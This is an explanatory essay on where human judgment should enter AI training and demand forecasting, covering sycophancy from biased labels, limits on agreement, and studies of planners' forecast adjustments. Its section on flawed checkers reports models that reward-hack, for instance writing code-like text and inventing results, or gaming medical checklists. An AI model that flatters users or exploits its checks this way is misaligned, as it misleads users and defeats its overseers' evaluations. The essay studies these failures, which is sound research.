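Suppose a reviewer with the same 55 per cent lean rewrites one answer in ten before it reaches the user, and nobody retrains the chatbot. Her versions agree with the false belief 55 per cent of the time and the other answers 50 per cent of the time, so overall agreement is 50.5 per cent. If she rewrote every answer, overall agreement would be 55 per cent, the same as with labels at strength 1. If developers trained on her rewrites, optimisation could exaggerate her lean as it does the labellers'.

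A rule, by contrast, applies one judgment to every response. Suppose someone must choose between a rule that the chatbot should support the user's view and a rule that it should correct false beliefs, and has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the first. If the chatbot follows the chosen rule perfectly, the expected rate of agreement with the user is also 55 per cent, but the actual rate will be either 100 per cent or zero.

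| Route | Agreement with false beliefs, from a start of 50% | What limits the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rewrites one answer in ten | 50.5% | The number of answers she rewrites |
| Preference labels, at strengths 1, 5 and 10 | 55%, 73% and 88% | Optimisation strength and the starting model's habits |
| Mistaken rule covering a fifth of cases | 60% | The scope of the rule |
| Mistaken rule covering every case | 100% | Nothing, until someone changes the rule |
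| Labels plus a limit at the starting rate | 50% | The accuracy of the limit and of the detector |

Whether biased labels or a mistaken rule does more harm depends on the strength of optimisation and the share of cases the rule covers. The rule is worse if it covers more than 46 per cent of cases at strength 5, or more than 76 per cent at strength 10.

The same calculation applies to good judgment. If labellers preferred correction 55 per cent of the time, training would cut agreement to 45, 27 or 12 per cent at the three strengths, whereas a reviewer with the same preference would cut it only to 49.5 per cent. Keeping people's judgments out of training limits the damage from their biases, but it also leaves most of what they know unused.

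### A limit on agreement

The limit in the table's last row is the requirement that Shapira and colleagues propose, that training may not raise agreement with false beliefs. For each message, the penalty $\lambda$ on an agreeing answer's score is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{kr} \mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{kr} \mid A=0]}\right\}$$

In the 55 per cent example, the fraction equals $e^{0.20k}$, so the penalty is 0.20 at any strength and exactly cancels the labellers' lean toward agreement. The penalty does not change the ranking among correcting answers, so the chatbot can still learn from labellers which corrections are clearer or kinder. If labellers already favour correction strongly enough to lower agreement, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual.

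The limit stops training from making the fault worse but does not repair it. A chatbot that agreed with half of all false beliefs before training will agree with half of them afterwards. Developers who want less agreement would have to set a lower threshold. If they mistakenly set it at 60 per cent, agreement at strength 5 would settle at 60 per cent.

Calculating a separate penalty for every message is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that limits average agreement. This protects some users less than others. For example, if two kinds of message are equally common, one with a reward gap of 0.40 and the other with none, a penalty of 0.20 on both at strength 5 gives 73 per cent agreement on the first kind and 27 per cent on the second. The average is still 50 per cent, so the penalty meets the limit, but users who send the first kind of message get a much more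 sycophantic chatbot than before.

Such penalties have some experimental support. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted its output from the reward. Optimising for the new reward made several open-source language models less sycophantic. This shows that a penalty can work, but not that the theorem's exact penalty preserves more of the benefits of ordinary training than a cruder one would.

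A chatbot that resists users may also resist good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) compared how often models adopted suggestions from users and from apparently reliable sources. The model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for these the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from users and 27 per cent from the reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent and 98 per cent. Prompts and internal adjustments that made models less sycophantic also made them less responsive to reliable sources, and the two declines were correlated at about 0.9.

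A training constraint limited to false beliefs might do better than those interventions, which did not include one. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a training method with which three models resisted false suggestions and still accepted between 65 and 80 per cent of users' valid corrections. But if the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one, a penalty of 0.20 at strength 10 can cut the model's agreement with a user who is right from 90 to 55 per cent.

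### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A correct limit on agreement restrains the labellers' bias. Constraints don't always restrain human bias, though, because the people who write them also make errors, and those errors have fewer chances to cancel out than the labellers' errors do.

Random mistakes in labels make real preferences look weaker than they are, even though the mistakes average out. If labellers prefer correction 75 per cent of the time but press the wrong button in a fifth of cases, only about 65 per cent of the labels will favour correction. Collecting more labels makes that figure more precise but doesn't bring it back to 75.

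Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that raters share either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such a bias. In one of their illustrations, strain shifts the preference in a fifth of the labels by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference from 50 to 53 per cent. At strength 10, that would raise the favoured kind of answer's share from 50 to 77 per cent. They present this as a hypothesis and have not measured such a shift in real labels.

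Methods for handling noisy labels may not help. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested methods on simulated control tasks in which labelling errors depended on features of the behaviour. A leading noise-resistant method did much worse in some of these tests, and a method with no protection against noise beat it in most settings.

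A committee that writes a rule can catch a careless mistake, but developers cannot rely on it to remove a bias that its members share. If 101 people voted independently and each had a 55 per cent chance of favouring the wrong rule, the majority would choose it 84 per cent of the time.

Training can also amplify a rule's errors, because a model can learn to produce outputs that the rule wrongly rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on arithmetic, using an automatic checker to provide the reward, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy collapsed,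 because the model learned to write code-like text and invent the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the accuracies as 64 per cent with "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent with "python", compared with 86 per cent under an accurate checker.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. A rule that forbids too much can still do lasting harm if it leaves the model no alternative, for example by rejecting every answer on a subject.

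The initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. When a checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true one, training plateaued. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse outcome, because training steadily pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates. Gupta and Joshi similarly concluded from 58 studies that whether a model can learn to exploit an error matters more than how common the error is. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Tolerance of random errors also varies between models. One Qwen model came within four percentage points of its normal accuracy when 40 per cent of questions had reversed rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent.

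Training can go wrong when the rules for judging open-ended answers leave something out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained against a checklist of criteria for good answers. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Scoring the same checklist as a whole, instead of adding up separate items, recovered almost 40 per cent of the loss, so part of the loss came from how developers combined the criteria.

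Better checking of outputs against a rule does not make up for what the rule leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a strong language model checked medical answers against a checklist during training. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the checklist preferred the original model on 78 per cent.

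Detector errors can cause the same problem for the limit on agreement. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten because the agreement is only implied. The starting model then gives 45 per cent agreeing answers that the detector recognises and 5 per cent that it misses. If developers hold recognised agreement at 45 per cent and train at strength 10 on labels with the 55 per cent lean, missed agreement grows to 23 per cent. Total agreement is then 68 per cent, which is better than the 88 per cent without a limit but well above the intended 50. The detector's count is still 45 per cent, so developers will find the increase only if people judge a sample of the trained chatbot's answers without relying on the detector.

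## Company records of people adjusting forecasts

So far the size of people's biases has been an assumption. Demand forecasting lets researchers measure it, because companies store the statistical forecast, the planner's final figure and the actual sales for each product and period. The planners' forecasts affected real stock, and the planners often had information that the software lacked.

At the start of each month or week, software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then meet to review promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and recent errors, and agree on a final figure. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe such meetings at four companies based in Britain: a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The pharmaceutical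 company held 17 a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

To calculate the Forecast Value Added, companies subtract the error of the final forecast from that of the statistical one. Suppose a planner expects promotions to lift the sales of two products:

| | Statistical forecast | Final forecast | Actual sales | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 400 (29%) | 100 (7%) |
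| Product B | 300 | 500 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 300 (150%) |
| Average | | | | 250 (39%) | 200 (79%) |

She reduced the average error by a fifth in units, but doubled the average percentage error, which is the measure companies use most.

### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from the four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer. Fildes and Goodwin put the manufacturers' gain at 3.6 percentage points of average percentage error. An earlier paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives figures that show this modest gain to be the net result of two large and opposite effects:

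| | Forecasts changed | Mean error before and after | Median error before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

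Only about 12,900 of the 66,068 forecasts in the 2006 data are evidence on adjustment, because planners left the rest unchanged. Most of the unchanged forecasts came from the retailer, where four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week. Planners also chose which forecasts to change. At the manufacturers, the forecasts they lowered had a much larger mean error before adjustment than the ones they raised, so there was more room for improvement.

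At the manufacturers, upward changes usually helped a little, as the medians show, but a minority did so much damage that the mean got worse. Many of these were in the wrong direction, raising a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that avoiding half of the wrong upward changes would have improved the manufacturers' accuracy by 7 percentage points. They attribute the wrong changes to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They found no evidence that planners had simply expected the effects of promotions too early.

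They also suggest that a ban on upward changes would have increased the gain from 3.6 points to more than 20. That figure matches the gain on the lowered forecasts alone. Counting the 4,013 raised forecasts as unchanged gives an average gain of about 9 points across all the adjusted forecasts.

Planners were repeatedly too optimistic when they adjusted forecasts. At the manufacturers, 66 per cent of the forecasts they raised turned out too high, compared with 46 per cent of those they lowered. Their optimism therefore affected thousands of forecasts, even though no model had learned it.

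Larger changes tended to be better. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74 per cent of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller half. For downward changes the figures were 79 and 63 per cent. At the retailer, only 36 per cent of the smaller upward changes went in the right direction, which is worse than chance. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners make a large change only when they have good information, because managers will notice if it goes wrong. If so, telling planners to make bigger changes would not make them more accurate.

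They suspect that planners make many of the small changes just to show that they are doing their job. Yet the 2006 paper found little benefit in forbidding the smaller half of the changes. On data held back for testing, forbidding them raised the manufacturers' mean error from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent for upward changes and from 29.8 to 36.0 per cent for downward ones, partly because it also removed small cuts in the right direction. The better argument against small changes is the time they take. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add* similarly found that the smallest quarter of overrides did little to improve accuracy. Larger cuts tended to improve it, but larger increases made forecasts worse, and the study attributes many of the increases to pressure to meet financial goals.

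The retailer's results looked especially bad because its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling that figure a forecast. Some of their apparent optimism was therefore a reasonable allowance against running out, although they had never decided how large it should be. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports a related tendency in a laboratory experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more prone to forecast too high during promotions when the target for product availability was high.

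### Why the error measure matters

Percentage errors exaggerate the harm done by upward changes. The worst increases tend to occur where sales turn out low, as with product B, and dividing the error by a small sales figure inflates the percentage. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) examined 4,779 adjustments from an extended set of data for one of the four companies, a maker of household and personal care products. Even after they removed the most extreme values, the adjustments appeared to raise the mean percentage error from 34.5 to 37.2.

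They recommend a different measure. For each product, they divide the average error after adjustment by the average error before it. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios across products, giving more weight to products with more forecasts, so that halving the error for one product offsets doubling it for another. In the two-product example, the ratios are 0.25 and 3, and their geometric mean is 0.87, a gain of 13 per cent. On the company's data, adjustments reduced the error by 10 per cent overall. The reduction was still much larger for downward changes, at 29 per cent, than for upward ones, at 4 per cent. By this measure, the planners' increases were of little use, but they were not harmful overall.

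### How much private information the planners added

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025, *International Journal of Forecasting*) is the largest analysis, applying one framework to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for only just over half of products, and results varied widely between data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a range of 16.5 to 84.4 per cent from an earlier version, apparently the share of products whose accuracy improved.

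Adjustment can reduce total error even when only about half of the changes improve the forecast. The planner in the example improved the forecast for only one of her two products and still reduced the total error by a fifth. A more troubling result is that planners seemed to react to irrelevant or less informative cues, with only weak evidence that they made effective use of relevant information that the software lacked. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast as one thing that prompts adjustments. If last month's sales missed the forecast by chance, the miss is no reason to change the next forecast.

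Some adjustments may also have improved accuracy only because the software was poor. When the retailer's planners lowered the software's forecasts, they reduced the mean error from 40.9 per cent to 28.5 per cent, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given 24.5 per cent, according to the 2006 paper. The manufacturers' downward adjustments are better evidence of private information, because they brought the error to 26.6 per cent, whereas repeating the previous month's sales would have given 41.4 per cent.

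### When managers' overrides help and when incentives spoil them

Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a car-parts retailer in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. Each store has room for about 25,000 of nearly half a million parts. A model recommends which ones to stock, and managers can override it. In one product category, managers overrode 48 per cent of the recommendations. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38 per cent of all decisions, or roughly four in five overrides. Managers' judgment was more valuable for new parts, which had little sales history, and for parts with volatile demand.

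Some of the stores belonged to independent owners, who seemed keener to save cash and suspected the model was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model no more often for these stores, but 37 per cent of those overrides were downward, compared with 7 per cent for stores the company owned. The downward overrides made stocking decisions worse, because managers often rejected parts that would probably have sold. At the manufacturers, downward changes were more reliable than upward ones, but here they reflected pressure from people who wanted less stock, so a company that questioned only increases would have missed the problem.

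Other retail evidence conflicts on when people should intervene. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment with machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products. People's changes helped most on long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, whereas the car-parts managers did better where demand was volatile. The car-parts managers were deciding whether to stock a part, not predicting how many would sell, but it is unclear whether this difference explains the disagreement.

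Better forecasts do not always bring more profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, in which merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher on average than with automation alone. This is stronger evidence that overrides can raise profit than any comparison limited to forecasts that planners chose to change.

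### Removing the planners' bias statistically

If planners exaggerate in a regular way, a company can estimate the pattern from past adjustments and correct new ones. A model fitted in the 2006 paper predicts sales from the statistical forecast and the planner's change. At the manufacturers, the best fit used 45 per cent of an upward change and 99 per cent of a downward one. If a planner raised a forecast from 1,000 to 1,300, the model would predict about 1,120. At the retailer, the figures were 27 and 62 per cent.

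This correction lowered the manufacturers' mean error after upward changes from 42.5 to 32.9 per cent on the data held back for testing. The software alone had a mean error of 32.3 per cent, so by that measure the corrected forecasts were only about as accurate as the software's. The median error fell from 21.7 to 18.9 per cent, which was better than the software's 21.0. A simpler rule, which halves every adjustment, also reduced the mean error for increases but raised it for cuts from 29.8 to 49.3 per cent.

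Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, let the correction vary with the size of the adjustment. They found that about 10 per cent of the final forecasts' error was predictable from the adjustments. On held-back data from one company, planners' adjustments made the typical product's error about 7 per cent smaller than the software's, and removing the predictable bias increased that reduction to about 16 per cent. In the analysis of 147,000 forecasts, a correction for bias also improved the adjusted forecasts.

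This approach combines the two routes. Planners still judge one forecast at a time, but a general rule learned from many of those judgments removes the bias they share. It works because later sales show what the right forecast was, whereas someone who labels chatbot replies may never find out which reply was better. It can fail if planners change their behaviour. The 2006 paper warns that they may put in less effort once they know software will alter their figures, or may distort the figures to get around the correction.

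This kind of correction still leaves the reason for each change out of the model. Three of the four companies' systems had a place for notes, but planners filled it in so irregularly that they could not use the notes to explain past adjustments. The companies treated each promotion as a unique event, and a planner who knew one was coming could only change the forecast. The records include the forecast the company would have used without her change, but not the one the software would have made if she could have told it about the promotion.

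## Experiments on where judgment should enter a forecast

Company records show how planners' changes affected forecasts, but not how much the same knowledge would have helped if it had been built into the model. Experiments can test this, because researchers can give people the same information and vary what they do with it. There was reason to expect a difference, because psychologists had already found that in fields such as university admissions and medicine, people were better at choosing what a prediction should depend on than at making the prediction.

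### Choosing variables and combining them

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes several attempts to predict the ratings that teachers at the University of Oregon later gave to 111 graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated only 0.19 with the teachers', although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students. A regression on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on new data. An equally weighted sum of the same three variables, put on a common scale, reached 0.48.

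Equal weights still rely on judgment, because somebody had to pick those three variables and know that a higher value of each is a good sign. Dawes concludes that people select and code information well but combine it badly. His clearest example is a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

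A formula fitted to a judge's predictions can even be more accurate than the judge. At the University of Illinois, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures. Researchers fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions, without using the actual grades, and every model predicted the grades better than its judge had. Such a model always gives each measure the judge's usual weight, so it removes much of the judge's random error but keeps any systematic bias. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their models (74 per cent correct against 72). When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios in the models, most of them predicted better than their loan officers.

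These findings favour letting people shape the model. People can say which variables belong in it and whether each should raise or lower the forecast, and the weights can then be estimated from the data. For example, they can require that a promotion's estimated uplift never be negative. People can also narrow down the combinations of variables that a model considers. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* points out that ten variables form 45 pairs and 120 triples, which are too many for a model to estimate comfortably, but a person may be able to pick out the few that matter.

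Such help is most valuable when data are scarce. Dawes says that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per variable before they predict better than equal weights. But his case against human judgment covers only predictions where the person and the formula have the same inputs. A planner who has heard about next month's television campaign has information that the formula lacks, and she needs a way to supply it.

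### Six methods compared

Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) made the closest direct comparison of training constraints and direct corrections in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, using a laboratory experiment and a field study. They compared their new method, Human-Guided Learning, with five others.

To see how the six differ, suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units from past sales, but its data do not include an upcoming promotion. Past promotions added 300 units on average, but the planner expects total sales of 1,500.

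| Method | What the planner supplies | What the algorithm does | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | The final forecast | Nothing further | 1,500 |
| Quantitative correction | Her forecast | Corrects it for the pattern of her past errors | 1,225 |
| Forecast combination | Her forecast | Averages it with the software's | 1,250 |
| Judgment as a model input | Her forecast | Uses it as one variable among others and estimates its weight | 1,200, if it gets 40 per cent of the weight |
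| Integrative Judgment Learning | The event and an estimate of its strength | Learns how strength translates into sales | 1,350, if she rates it 5 and each point has been worth 70 units |
| Human-Guided Learning | Only the fact that the event will occur | Estimates the size of the effect from past events | 1,300 |

The figures illustrate the mechanics and do not rank the methods. For the correction, *Human judgment* gives a simple formula. A regression of past demand on the planner's past forecasts produces an intercept $a_0$ and a slope $a_1$, and the corrected forecast is

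$$a_0 + a_1 \times \text{forecast}$$

With $a_0 = 100$ and $a_1 = 0.75$, her 1,500 becomes 1,225. Averaging requires no estimation and halves any change she wanted to make, whether or not she had a good reason for it.

Brau and colleagues found Human-Guided Learning more accurate than adjustment, correction, combination, or the use of judgment as a model input. It performed about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning, and better in some circumstances. The field study used data from a partner company, covering more than three million events according to a University of Arkansas account. Because the study's forecasts concerned real products, the result is more persuasive than a laboratory ranking alone.

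Summaries of the research disagree about which of the two learning methods performed better. The University of Arkansas describes Human-Guided Learning as the more promising method, although not the most accurate, while Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-Centric Approach*, ranks Integrative Judgment Learning ahead of the other methods. It is safest to follow the original paper, which describes a near tie with an occasional advantage for Human-Guided Learning. Their ranking matters little for choosing between using judgment in training and using it to correct outputs, because in both methods the planner's knowledge enters the model and the algorithm produces the forecast.

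The near tie between Integrative Judgment Learning and Human-Guided Learning matters for deciding what to ask planners. Human-Guided Learning discards planners' estimates of strength, so Integrative Judgment Learning should have won clearly if those estimates contained a lot of private information. If they were mostly optimism, they should have made its forecasts visibly worse, unless the algorithm learned to discount them. The near tie suggests that the estimates either contained little useful information or had errors that offset it. For a company, that favours asking only for the flag, which takes less thought and leaves less room for a sales target to influence the forecast.

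Judgment as a model input was less accurate than Human-Guided Learning, even though both methods put judgment into a model. The difference lies in what the planner enters. In Human-Guided Learning, she only flags the promotion. With judgment as a model input, she enters a whole forecast, which mixes her view of the promotion with her interpretation of the sales history. The software already has that history and can probably analyze it better.

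### Asking only for what the model lacks

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) analysed this mixing mathematically in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They compared two ways for a company to ask a planner for input to an algorithm. Companies usually ask for a *direct forecast* of sales. The paper's alternative is to ask for a *private information adjustment*, which is how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for what the planner knows and the algorithm does not use.

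A small calculation shows why the question matters. Let sales be $P + V$, where the algorithm can predict $P$ from public data and $V$ depends on the planner's private information. Her direct forecast is $P + V$ plus two random errors, one from processing the public data and one from processing the private information. The algorithm can subtract $P$, but both errors remain. Her private information adjustment is $V$ plus only the second error. If the noise in her answer has variance $n$ and $V$ has variance $v$, the best linear use of the answer leaves an error with variance

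$$\frac{v\,n}{v+n}$$

Suppose $V$ has a standard deviation of 100 units, so the forecast would typically be 100 units off without her.

| Random error on public data | Random error on private information | Error left with a direct forecast | Error left with a private information adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 82 | 71 |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove results that show the same pattern. When people make random errors, the private information adjustment is the better question to ask them. Its advantage grows with their error on public data and shrinks with their error on private information. A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well with either question. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

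The private information adjustment resembles the ordinary adjustments planners already make, but differs in two ways. First, the algorithm uses the planner's answer as evidence and sets its weight, whereas an ordinary adjustment takes effect in full. Second, the planner is asked only about information the algorithm does not use. Ordinary adjustments have no such limit, and planners often react to the sales history or to the software's last error.

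Those reactions may become stronger as companies adopt AI. According to *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, published by the University of Arkansas, people expect more of AI, so they often react more strongly to its forecasting errors than to similar errors from traditional systems. Past errors are public data, which a model can take into account without a planner's help.

Even people who have useful private information may not use it selectively. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people use "naïve advice-weighting", which means they form their own prediction and then average it with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight every time. As a result, people stay too close to the algorithm's prediction when they know something important and move too far from it when they don't.

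In a hypothetical example, software forecasts sales of 1,000 units for each of two products, and a planner guesses 1,300 for each. She knows of a promotion for the first product, which will sell 1,300. Her guess for the second is a reaction to a meaningless upturn last month, and that product will sell 1,000. If she gives her guess a weight of one half, both forecasts are 1,150 and wrong by 150. A larger weight improves the first forecast and worsens the second by the same amount, so the average error is 150 at any constant weight. If she used her guess only when she had private information, and the software's forecast otherwise, both forecasts would be right.

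Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the expected bias towards constant weights, which increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards changing the forecast only for private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

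These remedies leave people in charge of the final number, so they improve direct correction of forecasts without replacing it. They also take little effort, since a company can list the model's inputs beside each forecast even if nobody can explain the model. Van Hove recommends going further and showing planners which factors drove a particular machine-learning forecast. The experiments support the simpler list of inputs, which is enough to show a planner whether the model includes the promotion she has in mind.

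Two methods in the six-way comparison also have the constant-weight problem. Simple averaging applies a constant weight, and a standard correction applies the same slope to every forecast. Both can reduce a planner's general tendency to exaggerate, but neither separates the forecasts where she has information from the rest. A flag does, as long as she uses it only for real events.

### How planners use flags in practice

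That condition is hard to meet. In *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) studied a British retailer whose planners could either adjust a forecast or change the model behind it, for example by adding a variable for a special event. She calls the second practice judgmental model tuning. Planners could identify important events, but tuning was less effective than she expected because they added variables inconsistently and too often.

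Flagging too many events lowers the estimated effect of those that deserved a flag, as the flag on a cancelled promotion did in the first example. If only five of ten flagged weeks had a promotion, the estimated uplift falls from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent, and the model forecasts 1,140 units for each flagged week. That is 160 units too low for the weeks with a promotion and 140 too high for the weeks without one.

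Flags give companies some protection because they leave a record. An analyst can test whether a kind of event has had any detectable effect on past sales and drop it if it has not. A changed number is much harder to audit if nobody wrote down the reason for it. Sroginis still considers model tuning promising because it takes less mental effort than adjustment and one change can serve many products, although a mistake in that change would affect all of them.

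Better software may improve planners' judgment before it reaches either the model or the forecast. In a laboratory experiment, Sroginis gave participants a mixture of useful statements and hype about a product. They relied mainly on the model's forecast but also reacted to statements that were far too optimistic. In a second experiment, the software broke the information into parts, and participants forecast more accurately and made fewer, smaller adjustments.

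Simpler tasks also save time, which matters when measuring how much knowledge is used per unit of effort. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) describes another way to combine planners' judgment with an algorithm. In an online experiment, the method reduced planning time by 38 per cent compared with traditional judgmental forecasting.

Revilla and colleagues ran a field experiment that varied how many steps of a forecasting process people could influence. It took place at a multinational consumer goods maker that supplies one of China's largest online retailers, and the forecasting system used the retailer's data to improve the supplier's forecasts. Under *automation*, people configured and trained the system but did not change its predictions. Under *adjustable automation*, they intervened at the main steps, and under *augmentation*, they intervened at every step.

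People's interventions helped with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, but were least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty, where automation suited the task better. One plausible reason is that recent data contain most of what anyone can know about next week, and people are tempted to react to the remaining variation, which is noise. For longer-range forecasts, a planner may know about next quarter's product launch long before it affects sales.

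*Human Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (Ma, 2020) reports that the team assigned products to the groups at random. This is a strength of the design because planners could not pick the forecasts that looked easiest to improve, whereas in the company records they could. Comparisons with the control group are harder to interpret. According to Ma's summary, planners in that group ignored the retailer's data and worked from the supplier's national forecast, so the other groups differed from it in both data and process. The experiment shows when people should intervene, but it did not test a flag against an override.

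### Cases the model cannot tell apart

A company or hospital could also use experts only where the model can get nothing more from its data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for finding such cases before anyone knows the outcome. Its main example is atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. A model predicts it from a chest X-ray, while a doctor may also have examined the patient. If two patients have identical X-rays and the doctor can tell which one has atelectasis, she must have information that the X-ray lacks.

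Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so the method looks for groups of patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Let $X$ be the model's input, $Y$ the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of models under consideration. A group $S$ is *α-indistinguishable* if

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

Within such a group, a higher prediction from any of the models says almost nothing about who is more likely to be ill. The method then has three steps:

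1. Divide all cases into groups that meet this condition.
2. Within each group, use past cases to fit a regression of the outcome on the expert's prediction.
3. For a new case, find its group and apply that group's regression to the expert's prediction.

Alur and colleagues prove that in every group the average squared error is lower than that of any model in $\mathcal{F}$ by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$$

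where $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's prediction and the covariance is taken within the group. When this quantity is negative, the theorem guarantees no improvement. The proof rests on two facts. Since no model can tell the group's members apart, none can do much better than predicting the group's average for everyone. A regression on the expert's prediction reduces that error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of her predictions, and predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most one quarter.

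Suppose half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and the doctor's yes-or-no diagnosis is right 70 per cent of the time for both ill and healthy patients. Predicting 50 per cent for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. The regression learns to predict 70 per cent when she says yes and 30 per cent when she says no, which lowers the error to 0.21. The covariance between diagnosis and illness is 0.10, so the formula also gives an improvement of 0.04. If her diagnosis were unrelated to the illness, the regression would give it no weight.

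The expert's weight can therefore differ between groups, which avoids the flaw in constant-weight averaging. In the X-ray task, doctors were not more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients. Human judgment also added a lot in cases where several models agreed, so agreement between models was not a good reason to leave the doctor out.

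This method combines the two routes, as the statistical correction of planners' adjustments does, and each group's regression corrects the expert's consistent errors. It needs enough past cases with both an expert prediction and a known outcome, and it cannot correct bias in the recorded outcomes.

### Language models that adjust forecasts

In some recent systems, a language model adjusts the statistical forecast instead of a planner. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the travel company Trip.com. The language model looks up holidays, past events and other evidence, then changes the forecast through a few permitted operations, such as multiplying the figures for a range of dates or replacing the figure for one day. A checking program prevents it from altering past sales or the original forecast, and the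 system logs each accepted change with the evidence for it.

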